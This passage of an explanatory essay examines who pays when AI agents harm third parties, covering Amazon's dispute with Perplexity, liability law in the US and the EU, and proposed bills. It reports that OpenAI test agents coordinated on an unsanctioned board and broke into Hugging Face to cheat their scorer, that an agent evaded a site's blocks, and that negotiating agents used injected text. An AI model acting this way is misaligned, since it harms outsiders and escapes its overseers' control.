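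He also accepts that poor people may sell their rights cheaply because they need the cash. He suggests giving everyone a basic agent through public vouchers, and deciding questions about a community's character by equal votes instead of payments. Vouchers would help people who have no agent, but they would still have less money to bargain with and perhaps a weaker model.

Experiments suggest that how well an agent bargains depends on the quality of its model. Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), had language models haggle on behalf of buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Different models got significantly different deals for the people they represented, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents that followed instructions written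 by competition entrants. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, and dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some tactics had no human equivalent, such as sending the other agent text designed to override its instructions.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market that Gagan Bansal and colleagues built at Microsoft, AI agents struggled mainly with the market's size. Leading models came close to the best possible result when given ideal search results, but did much worse as the market grew. They also tended to take the first offer, so a faster reply gave 10 to 30 times as much advantage as a better offer. Current models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But all three experiments tested deals between parties who had come to trade, and bargaining is harder between an operator and a stranger who has never heard of its agent.

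### Who may turn an agent away?

Website owners and AI companies are now fighting over this kind of right, and some sites have started charging for automated visits. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, began a private test of a scheme called pay-per-crawl. A site can admit an AI crawler (a program that collects web pages) for free, block it, or charge it for each request. A crawler that hasn't agreed to pay receives the error code 402, "Payment Required", and the price. Cloudflare collects the payments.

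A posted price removes the haggling, but the site still has to guess what visitors would pay. With the values in the earlier example, a site with costs of $20 earns most on average by charging $60, so it turns away an operator who would have paid $50. Posted pricing also works only if the site can recognise and block the crawler, and both are in dispute when an agent shops for a user.

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon. As Judge Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not allow this, and Perplexity chose not to have the browser signal when the assistant was active. Amazon's complaint, quoted in PPC Land's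 *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that evaded it. Perplexity disputes that it did so knowingly.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 and, according to CX Dive, asked for both damages and an injunction. An injunction would have let Amazon keep Perplexity's shopping agent out or set its own price for access, while damages would have made Perplexity pay for what it had already done. Amazon may well have wanted to sell access. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that Amazon's chief executive had told investors a few days earlier that the company was "having conversations" with possible agent partners.

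A district judge granted the injunction in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted it on 4 August. Amazon had relied mainly on an anti-hacking law that applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Smith held that, on the facts before the court, the user accesses Amazon's computers and the assistant is the user's tool. He also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and noted that Amazon can still set terms of service for its customers. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case is back in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon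 blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

So Perplexity has avoided an injunction but has not won a right of entry, and sites can still use technical blocks. Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, on 20 September after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well. According to Constantin, Amazon's objections include that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods.

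The dispute with Meta counts against the view that transaction costs are the main obstacle to bargaining. Amazon and Meta are already business partners, so they have no trouble finding each other, and negotiating would cost each of them little. Perhaps no deal would be efficient, because Muse costs Amazon more than it is worth to Meta and its users. But the law is also unsettled, which gives each company a reason to wait and see whether it will get the right for free.

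Contract terms would move some of the risk to users. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling, but in comments on the same post the law professor Eric Goldman asks what it means for Perplexity's users. If more sites ban agents in their terms, people could unknowingly incur serious liability unless they check every site for permission. Goldman also sees the case for backing a site owner who has clearly refused access.

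### A right of access set by law

The AI AGENT Act would take part of this choice away from Amazon. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced it on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, it went to the Senate's commerce committee. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* sets out how the right would work. Users could appoint an agent registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and large platforms would have to admit it on the same terms as the user. A platform could set reasonable limits on how many requests an agent makes, and charge the provider or restrict the agent if it exceeds them. A platform could also refuse an agent on security grounds, but the provider would have 14 days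 to fix the problem and could appeal to the FTC.

The bill therefore gives the user a right of access up to the limit and creates something close to a payment rule above it. This would stop a large platform from holding out, and a charge for excess requests resembles a harm-based fee. But someone would still have to estimate harm to decide which limits and fees are reasonable, and bargaining was supposed to avoid that problem. The bill would also miss part of the current dispute because, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, it does not address agents that control the user's own browser, as Comet does.

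The bill does less for other third parties. An agent would have to avoid foreseeable harm to its user, but not to the stranger on a waitlist. Because a small retailer is not a large platform, it would not have to admit agents, but it would not gain the express power to charge them either. The FTC would have to develop proposals for preventing harm to businesses from an agent's fraud, misuse or genuine mistakes, but the bill does not say who bears the loss when a registered agent does something its user never authorised.

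## Who pays for an agent's harm under the law as it stands?

No federal law in the United States determines who bears the loss when an agent does something nobody authorised. A victim has to rely on older rules about carelessness, faulty products, employers and hacking. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of these rules because OpenAI and outside investigators published so much about it.

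OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many were stuck on tasks that turned out to be impossible. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it, and some joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents obtained limited private data. Their scores did not improve, because the scorer never ran the check they were trying to fool.

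OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, so Hugging Face had an obvious company to sue. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI says that it connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and notified Hugging Face. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have learned who was responsible.

### Did OpenAI compensate Hugging Face?

OpenAI has apparently not paid Hugging Face. Hugging Face asked for full records of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither. Four days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, spoke of "good conversations" with OpenAI and said he did not want to sue. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, reports that he described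 his company as a start-up of about 200 people with neither the legal resources nor the will to spend its time on a lawsuit. OpenAI's August account lists many repairs to its own systems but no payment to Hugging Face, and neither company appears to have announced one since.

Delangue wanted the $100 million of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defences, so the figure doesn't measure the company's loss. He was trying to bargain after the event, and his position was weak because the company had said publicly that it couldn't afford a lawsuit. That may change, since Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji*, reports that the chip maker Nvidia has agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Nvidia could easily pay for a lawsuit, but it would be suing a large customer.

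*The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) puts the cost of the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in at between $4 million and $15 million, though some of that may have come out of the existing research budget. None of that money went to Hugging Face or to the four other services that OpenAI had by then found its agents had breached.

### Negligence

If Hugging Face sued, negligence would be the natural claim. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a kind of loss the law compensates. American courts often decide what care is reasonable using a test named after the judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Comparing the $2 ownership check with the $4.50 of harm it prevents applies the same test.

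Hugging Face would have a strong case that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI already had software that monitors its agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though a court would want to know about the version that existed in July. An internal team had also noticed both the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, and the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what this meant.

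Few victims will have evidence like this. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, points out that a victim may be unable to tell whether the harm came from poor development or from the ordinary imperfection of a good system. But Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court can infer fault from the event itself, without opening the "black box", when a self-driving car runs a red light. Her example works because everyone knows that a careful driver stops at red lights, whereas courts have no such experience of what a carefully run agent does. And when the developer and the operator are different companies, the event alone doesn't reveal which of them was careless.

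A victim may be unable to prove causation even when the operator was clearly careless. Suppose an operator fails to monitor its agents, the agents cause 100 people to lose $10,000 each, and monitoring would have prevented 40 of those losses. Each victim can show only a 40% chance that monitoring would have prevented their loss. The ordinary rule requires them to show that it probably would have, so none of them recovers anything, although the neglect caused $400,000 of the losses. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical cases, in which a patient recovers for a lost chance of a better result. The damages are the harm multiplied by the probability that the neglect caused it. Each victim would then receive $4,000, and the operator would pay $400,000, which equals the harm its neglect caused. Courts may not accept this proposal. In *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991), a California appeals court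 declined to adopt the lost-chance rule even for doctors.

The type of loss may be the largest obstacle. Negligence law generally compensates people for injury and property damage, but not for *purely economic loss*, which is money lost without either. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's supreme court refused to let local businesses recover the income they lost when a huge gas leak emptied their neighbourhood. Hugging Face could argue that intruders who took control of its servers damaged its property, but a court might see the staff time spent cleaning up as purely economic loss. The stranger who lost his place on the gym waitlist has no property damage to claim for.

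Strict liability would at least remove the need to prove carelessness. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law. He still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

### Faulty products and employers

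American product liability is stricter than negligence for manufacturing flaws, which are departures from the intended design, such as a cracked brake. The maker pays for the harm they cause, however careful it was. But Herbosch explains that most harmful AI output comes from training, which courts usually treat as part of the design. The victim then has to show that the developer could reasonably have made the system safer, which is close to proving negligence. Herbosch would treat poor training data like a manufacturing flaw, making developers strictly liable for its effects. Makers must also warn users about a product's dangers, but these warnings do little to protect other people.

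Product liability law would probably not help Hugging Face. It applies to companies that sell or distribute products, and the model behind most of the attack was for OpenAI's internal use only. As a result, a developer may face less product liability for a dangerous experimental model than for a safer one that it sells.

Outsiders are now testing these rules in suits over products already on sale. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit by a woman who says the chatbot fed the delusions of a user who stalked her. She alleges negligence, defective design and failure to warn. Florida's attorney general also alleges strict liability and public nuisance in a separate ChatGPT suit filed on 1 June, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) called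 the legal theories in an earlier group of ChatGPT cases untested.

An employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them with care. A similar rule for software would make operators pay for their agents' misconduct without proof of carelessness. But an employer is liable only because the employee has committed a wrong, and software can't commit one because it isn't a legal person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. On that view, an operator is liable for its own conduct, much as it would be if it used a faulty machine.

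If courts did extend the rule, they would have to decide which acts belong to an agent's job. Employers are usually liable when employees break the rules to get the employer's work done, but usually not when employees are pursuing their own purposes. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test OpenAI had set them, which suggests that OpenAI would pay. But OpenAI found that some had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were collecting access and information for the group.

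Legal scholars disagree about how far the comparison with human agents should go. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt uses the law and economics of agency to identify problems with delegating work to an AI system, which may have information its user lacks, has discretion over how to act and may not act in the user's interests. He argues that the usual remedies, such as incentives, monitoring and penalties, may work poorly on systems that act very fast and whose decisions nobody can interpret, so we need new legal and technical arrangements. Herbosch thinks today's agents resemble ordinary products closely enough for courts to adapt existing law. He would place most of the liability on developers, who are best able to prevent defects, and some on users who knew a system's risks and used it recklessly. He accepts that more capable agents may eventually require rules based on the agent's own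 behaviour.

### Hacking without a hacker

Breaking into another company's servers is normally a crime, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets victims sue whoever did it. Its main provisions apply to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack. Some of the agents' reasoning recorded that they were attacking an outside service, but victims can't sue an agent. Nor can they use the Act to sue over negligently designed software.

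The Ninth Circuit's August ruling that Perplexity's assistant is its user's tool partly fills this gap. By the same reasoning, OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's servers through its agents, but a victim would still have to prove that OpenAI meant to. Proving intent is also a problem in Andrew's case, since he asked to move up a waitlist and nothing suggests that he told his assistant to remove anyone from it.

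In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), Gabriel Weil warns that current law may leave nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. His warning applies when the operator took reasonable care and the agent broke in anyway, and probably also when the victim lost only money. It would go too far if applied to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI may well be liable for negligence.

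Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, also told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the attack exposed gaps in the law. He suggested amending the federal hacking law so that people could sue developers and operators when an agent commits a cyberattack, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Several bills in Congress would also extend developers' liability.

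A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), is trying to use state law to get round the problem. It sued OpenAI on 29 September in what La Télé's *Une ONG poursuit OpenAI après le piratage de Hugging Face* (2026) calls the first known case of its kind. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law and wants a court order against further intrusions, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). LASST does not seek damages, and Hugging Face is not a party. OpenAI says the case is completely without merit.

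LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law that prevents companies from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of its case. California's anti-hacking law generally applies to people who act *knowingly*, so LASST may face much the same difficulty as it would under federal law.

### California's suit and the White House's position

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance, a very old rule against endangering or obstructing the public.

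According to the complaint, the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strong safeguards. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A private victim can expect even more trouble getting the records than a state with subpoena powers had.

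Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also said it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

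The nuisance claim lets the state act against a danger to everyone without waiting for a victim who is willing to sue, as an ordinary lawsuit would require. The complaint also argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Economists would call spending on this protection an external cost, and damages hardly ever cover it.

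But none of the remedies California seeks would make OpenAI pay according to the harm done. The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. OpenAI would owe up to $1.75 million if the court counted each of the 700 attacking agents as one violation, or up to $200,000 if it counted 80 losses of control. If it counted every customer whom OpenAI misled, the sum could be enormous. An order to give up profits would take what OpenAI gained, which may be far more or far less than what others lost. The penalties would go to public funds, so they would not compensate Hugging Face.

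The Trump administration says that existing liability law will do better than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build, and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, takes a similar view. Like Weil, who argues for liability over regulation, the administration would leave companies to work out how to be safe. But it assumes that current law makes creators liable, which Weil and the other legal experts Stanciuc cites doubt.

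### The European Union's new product rules

European victims will soon have a stronger claim, but only for some kinds of harm. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and settles an old dispute by defining software as a product, however the customer gets it. Member states must write the directive into national law.

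Any human being who suffers a covered loss can claim, including a bystander who never bought or used the product. Companies cannot. The directive covers these losses:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes

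Under the directive, someone injured by an agent can also claim lost earnings, because they follow from the injury. Purely economic loss, breach of privacy and discrimination do not count on their own. If an agent wipes a stranger's family photographs, he can claim the cost of recovering them. An architect whose drawings are wiped has no claim, and neither does the man on the gym waitlist.

The victim claims against the manufacturer, which for an AI system includes its developer. A company that sells the system under its own name counts as its manufacturer, and the maker of a faulty component can also be liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A company that substantially modifies a product also takes on the manufacturer's liability. The directive does not make an operator liable for merely buying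 and using an agent, so liability under it falls mostly on developers. It also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

The victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, but does have to prove the damage, a defect in the product, and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider whether the product can keep learning after its release. Because the victim must prove a defect, this falls short of the strict liability in the economic models. If courts decide that an agent which deletes the wrong file once in 10,000 tasks is as safe as people are entitled to expect, its developer owes nothing for those deletions, and the agent's price doesn't include compensation for them.

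Several rules in the directive make it easier for victims to prove their case. A victim who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the court presumes it once the victim shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Hugging Face had to ask OpenAI for its agents' records as a favour, but a private person with a claim under the directive could ask a judge to order their disclosure.

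Manufacturers can still avoid liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence could matter a good deal for agents, which often behave in ways their builders didn't expect. But a manufacturer can't avoid liability by blaming a software update it controlled or a safety update it failed to supply, and it can't limit its liability to the victim by contract.

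### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission had planned a second law to cover much of what the product rules leave out. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have helped victims who sued under national negligence law. Companies as well as individuals could have used it to sue operators as well as developers, for any loss that national law recognised. The court would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's behaviour if the victim proved that the defendant was at fault, that the fault had probably influenced the behaviour, and that the behaviour caused the damage. For high-risk systems, courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence.

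In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it expected no agreement on it, and it formally withdrew the proposal that October. Supporters of the withdrawal thought companies already had enough to deal with in the product rules and the EU's AI Act. Axel Voss, who led work on the proposal in the European Parliament, objected, and a group of consumer and civil-society organisations asked the Commission to start work on new liability rules. Andrea Bertolini's study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, published in July 2025, went further and recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems. His criticism of the withdrawn proposal has merit, because victims would still have had to prove fault.

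Businesses and people with purely economic losses depend on national laws that differ widely. France's general rule on fault can cover purely economic loss, while Germany's negligence law usually does not.

### How much of the harm these rules reach

| Harm to a third party | American law | The EU's revised product directive |
|---|---|---|
| An injury | Covered if the victim proves negligence or a defect | Covered if the product was defective |
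| Loss of a private person's files | Uncertain, and depends partly on whether a court treats files as property | Covered if the product was defective |
| Loss of a company's files | Uncertain for the same reason | Not covered |
| Lost sales or a lost place in a queue | Usually not covered by negligence law | Not covered |
| The cost of guarding against other people's agents | No damages, though a state may get a court order | Not covered |

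Negligence law can work even when total damages are low, because the threat of paying can still make operators careful. It fails when careless operators expect to avoid paying because the victim can't prove what happened or has lost only money.

Suppose the agent that clears unused files from shared servers handles files of which one in five belongs to a private person and the rest belong to companies. The $2 ownership check prevents $4.50 of expected harm per task, but the European directive would make the developer pay for only a fifth of that harm. Even if every private victim traced the loss and won, the check would save the developer only $0.90 a task in damages, which is less than it costs. The saving is the same as when victims of every kind could sue but traced only one harm in five.

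## What would strict liability change, and who should carry it?

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to show that the agent caused their loss, and the loss would still have to be a kind the law covers. How much a strict liability law changes therefore depends on which harms it covers and whom it holds liable, and the American proposals differ on both.

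### Why stop asking who was careless?

One argument for strict liability is that victims struggle to get the evidence they need to prove fault. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, says they face an impossible burden because a few laboratories keep their choices about design, training and safety to themselves. California's experience supports this argument, since the state has subpoena powers but says it got mostly public information from OpenAI.

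The other argument would hold even if victims could see everything. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines that he runs someone over in his SUV. A court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. In negligence cases, courts consider the level of care but not the level of activity, and Weil expects them to treat AI the same way. If OpenAI does all the standard testing before a release, and someone then tricks the model into running a massive internet scam, OpenAI will probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

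Weil thinks this matters more for AI than for driving, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced systems reliably safe. A developer can follow every best practice and still release something dangerous. The right precaution may be to wait until the techniques improve, but a court is unlikely to find a company negligent for not waiting. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm has to compare the profit from releasing now with the damages it would avoid by waiting.

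American law already imposes strict liability on people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, an activity is *abnormally dangerous*, and so subject to strict liability, if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil argues that courts can and should treat the creation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, as abnormally dangerous.

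Training the largest models is uncommon. Whether it is dangerous enough depends on a risk that experts dispute, as Weil admits. Using an agent to book fitness classes is not dangerous enough, so the doctrine would leave most everyday harms to negligence law. The doctrine also covers only physical harm, so it would not help a shop that lost sales, and the harm must be of the kind that makes the activity dangerous. The owner of a tiger is strictly liable if the tiger bites a visitor, but not if the visitor trips over it while it sleeps.

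Courts have also been slow to add to the class. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner refused to add shipping a toxic, flammable chemical by rail through a city. He reasoned that ordinary care could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. In his view, strict liability is for activities that care cannot make safe, where the aim is to get people to move the activity or do less of it. This reasoning supports Weil's argument for systems that nobody knows how to control, but weakens it for cases like the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI had monitoring software and did not run it.

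The legal scholar Ramakrishnan would keep negligence law but make it easier for victims to use. When a model does something that closely resembles a crime or a deliberate wrong, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Victims could also recover for economic or emotional injury when the model's behaviour resembles serious human wrongdoing. Both changes would help Hugging Face, because breaking into a company's servers is a crime when a person does it. But a developer that convinced the jury it had been careful would still owe nothing.

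### What the proposals would do

The White House has come close to demanding strict liability without a law to support it. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force told companies on 9 October to remedy "any and all harm" from incidents involving their models or face unspecified consequences. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for three changes to the law that would make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

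Four proposals from members of Congress and one from the Future of Life Institute would change who pays. None is law.

| Proposal | Who is liable | For what harm | Fault standard | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and operators in some cases | Injury, property damage, financial or reputational loss, severe distress | Negligence for design and warnings, strict liability for a defective product | In the Senate Judiciary Committee since September 2025 |
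| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developers of frontier models | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Strict liability | A text for legislators to adopt, from July 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Operators and developers | Hacking | Recklessness for operators, lack of reasonable safeguards for developers | Public since 1 October 2026 |
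| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | Harm that agents cause to third parties | Strict liability | Discussion draft of 7 October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Models' unintended actions against third parties | Apparently strict liability | Discussion draft |

The most detailed text is the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill by U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so the stranger on the gym waitlist could at least claim the value of his class. It treats "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, which makes it hard for a developer to deny responsibility for an ability it never planned. A court could also infer a defect from the incident itself if such incidents ordinarily result from product defects.

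The strict liability in Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* is narrower than it first appears. A victim would not have to prove carelessness, but would have to prove that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it. OpenAI never distributed the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so it would probably escape this part of the bill. Although the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses, it gives the right to sue only to individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general, so Hugging Face might have no claim of its own. States could fill some of these gaps, because the bill would let them keep stronger protections.

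Accounts of Hawley's newer bill, with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, differ on what victims would have to prove, which could decide many cases. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), published just before the bill was announced, describes liability for reckless design and reckless deployment. Recklessness means ignoring a serious risk one knows about, whereas a careless developer may never have thought of the risk. Stanciuc describes a test that is easier for victims to meet, under which developers are liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

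*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives the fullest account and supports the easier test. The bill would amend the federal hacking law so that a developer faces civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. OpenAI knew, since it was testing that ability. A case over the Hugging Face attack would therefore depend on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable, and nobody would have to prove that it intended a break-in. An operator such as Andrew would be liable only for recklessness.

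It is also unclear whether the senators have introduced the bill or only announced it. In Hawley's own release, carried by Targeted News Service, they announce it, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they introduced it.

A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would go further by making developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Targeted News Service gives the bill's full name as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The SAFE AI Act draft, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), also protects third parties, but it combines liability with government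 evaluators inside AI companies.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would apply the blasting rule to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but only after a catastrophe. A developer would be strictly liable if its model destroyed $1 billion worth of property, but would face only the existing rules if the damage was $900 million. The bill makes the threshold easier to reach by counting losses over any 12 months towards the total. Even so, the threshold excludes nearly every incident so far, including the Hugging Face attack, unless a court found a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

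### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Most of these proposals charge developers, but Eastland points out that a model's behaviour also depends on whoever deploys it. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that when more than one party could prevent an accident, the law should put its cost on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost.

Suppose a record company runs an agent that asks video sites to remove pirated music. One request in 500 takes down a video that infringes nothing, which costs the video's maker $2,500, so the expected harm is $5 per request. The agent's developer could prevent these mistakes with better training, at $1 per request. The record company could prevent them by having an employee check each request, at $3. Either precaution alone is enough. In a second case, the mistakes come from peculiarities of the record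 company's catalogue, so its employee can spot them for $1 per request, while the developer would have to spend $3. If the two companies cannot strike a deal, the results are as follows.

| Who pays the video maker | Training costs $1, checking costs $3 | Training costs $3, checking costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer trains, at $1 | Developer trains, at $3 |
| Operator | Operator checks, at $3 | Operator checks, at $1 |
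| Each pays half | Developer trains, at $1 | Operator checks, at $1 |

Charging the wrong company still protects the video maker, but wastes $2 a request. With these numbers, splitting the damages equally would avoid that waste without anyone having to know the costs. Each company would expect to pay $2.50, so the one with the $1 precaution would take it and the other wouldn't. But if training cost $3 and checking cost $4, neither company would spend that much to save $2.50, and the $5 of harm would happen. Adding defendants makes this problem worse because each pays a smaller share. If the four possible payers on Axios's list each paid a quarter, or $1.25, none would buy a $2 precaution.

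A deal between the two companies would avoid the waste. A record company that owed all the damages would pay the developer up to $3 a request for better training. But a small operator can't easily tell how often a model makes mistakes, or whether the promised training worked. Calabresi suggested that when it is unclear who can prevent an accident most cheaply, the law should put the cost on the party best placed to pay someone else to prevent it. For agents that run on the developer's own servers, this is usually the developer, which already has a contract with every operator and can offer a discount to those who check their agents' work and cut off those who don't.

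That is a good reason to start with the developer, but it does little to justify exempting operators entirely. Under the AI LEAD Act, an operator that uses a system as intended is not liable while the system's developer can be sued and can pay. The operator is liable in the same way as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. In the reversed example, the Act would give the record company no reason to spend $1 on checking. State negligence law might give it one, if courts found no conflict with the federal rule.

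A better rule would make the developer strictly liable unless the operator was careless. In deciding whether the operator was careless, a court would have to consider what the developer had already done to prevent harm. A $3 check by the operator is worth making if it prevents $5 of harm, but it adds nothing if the developer has already spent $1 to prevent the same mistakes.

*Joint and several liability* protects the victim when one of the companies may be unable to pay. The victim can collect the full amount from either company, and the one that paid can then try to recover a share from the other. The Future of Life Institute would apply this rule among frontier developers, with each ultimately bearing a share based on its part in causing the harm. The AI LEAD Act uses the same phrase but limits each company's liability to the share of the harm its own conduct caused, which removes most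 of that protection. Instead, if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the Act lets the victim sue the operator for everything the developer would have owed.

### Contracts that move the bill

Companies can use contracts to change who pays for harm, whoever the law holds liable. In an *indemnity*, one company promises to reimburse another for damages. If the record company has indemnified the developer, the developer passes on any award and has no reason to spend $1 on training. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use such contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the model. These contracts matter more under California's AB 316. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains that under this law an operator can't argue that the AI acted on its own, even if the operator had little insight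 into how the model works.

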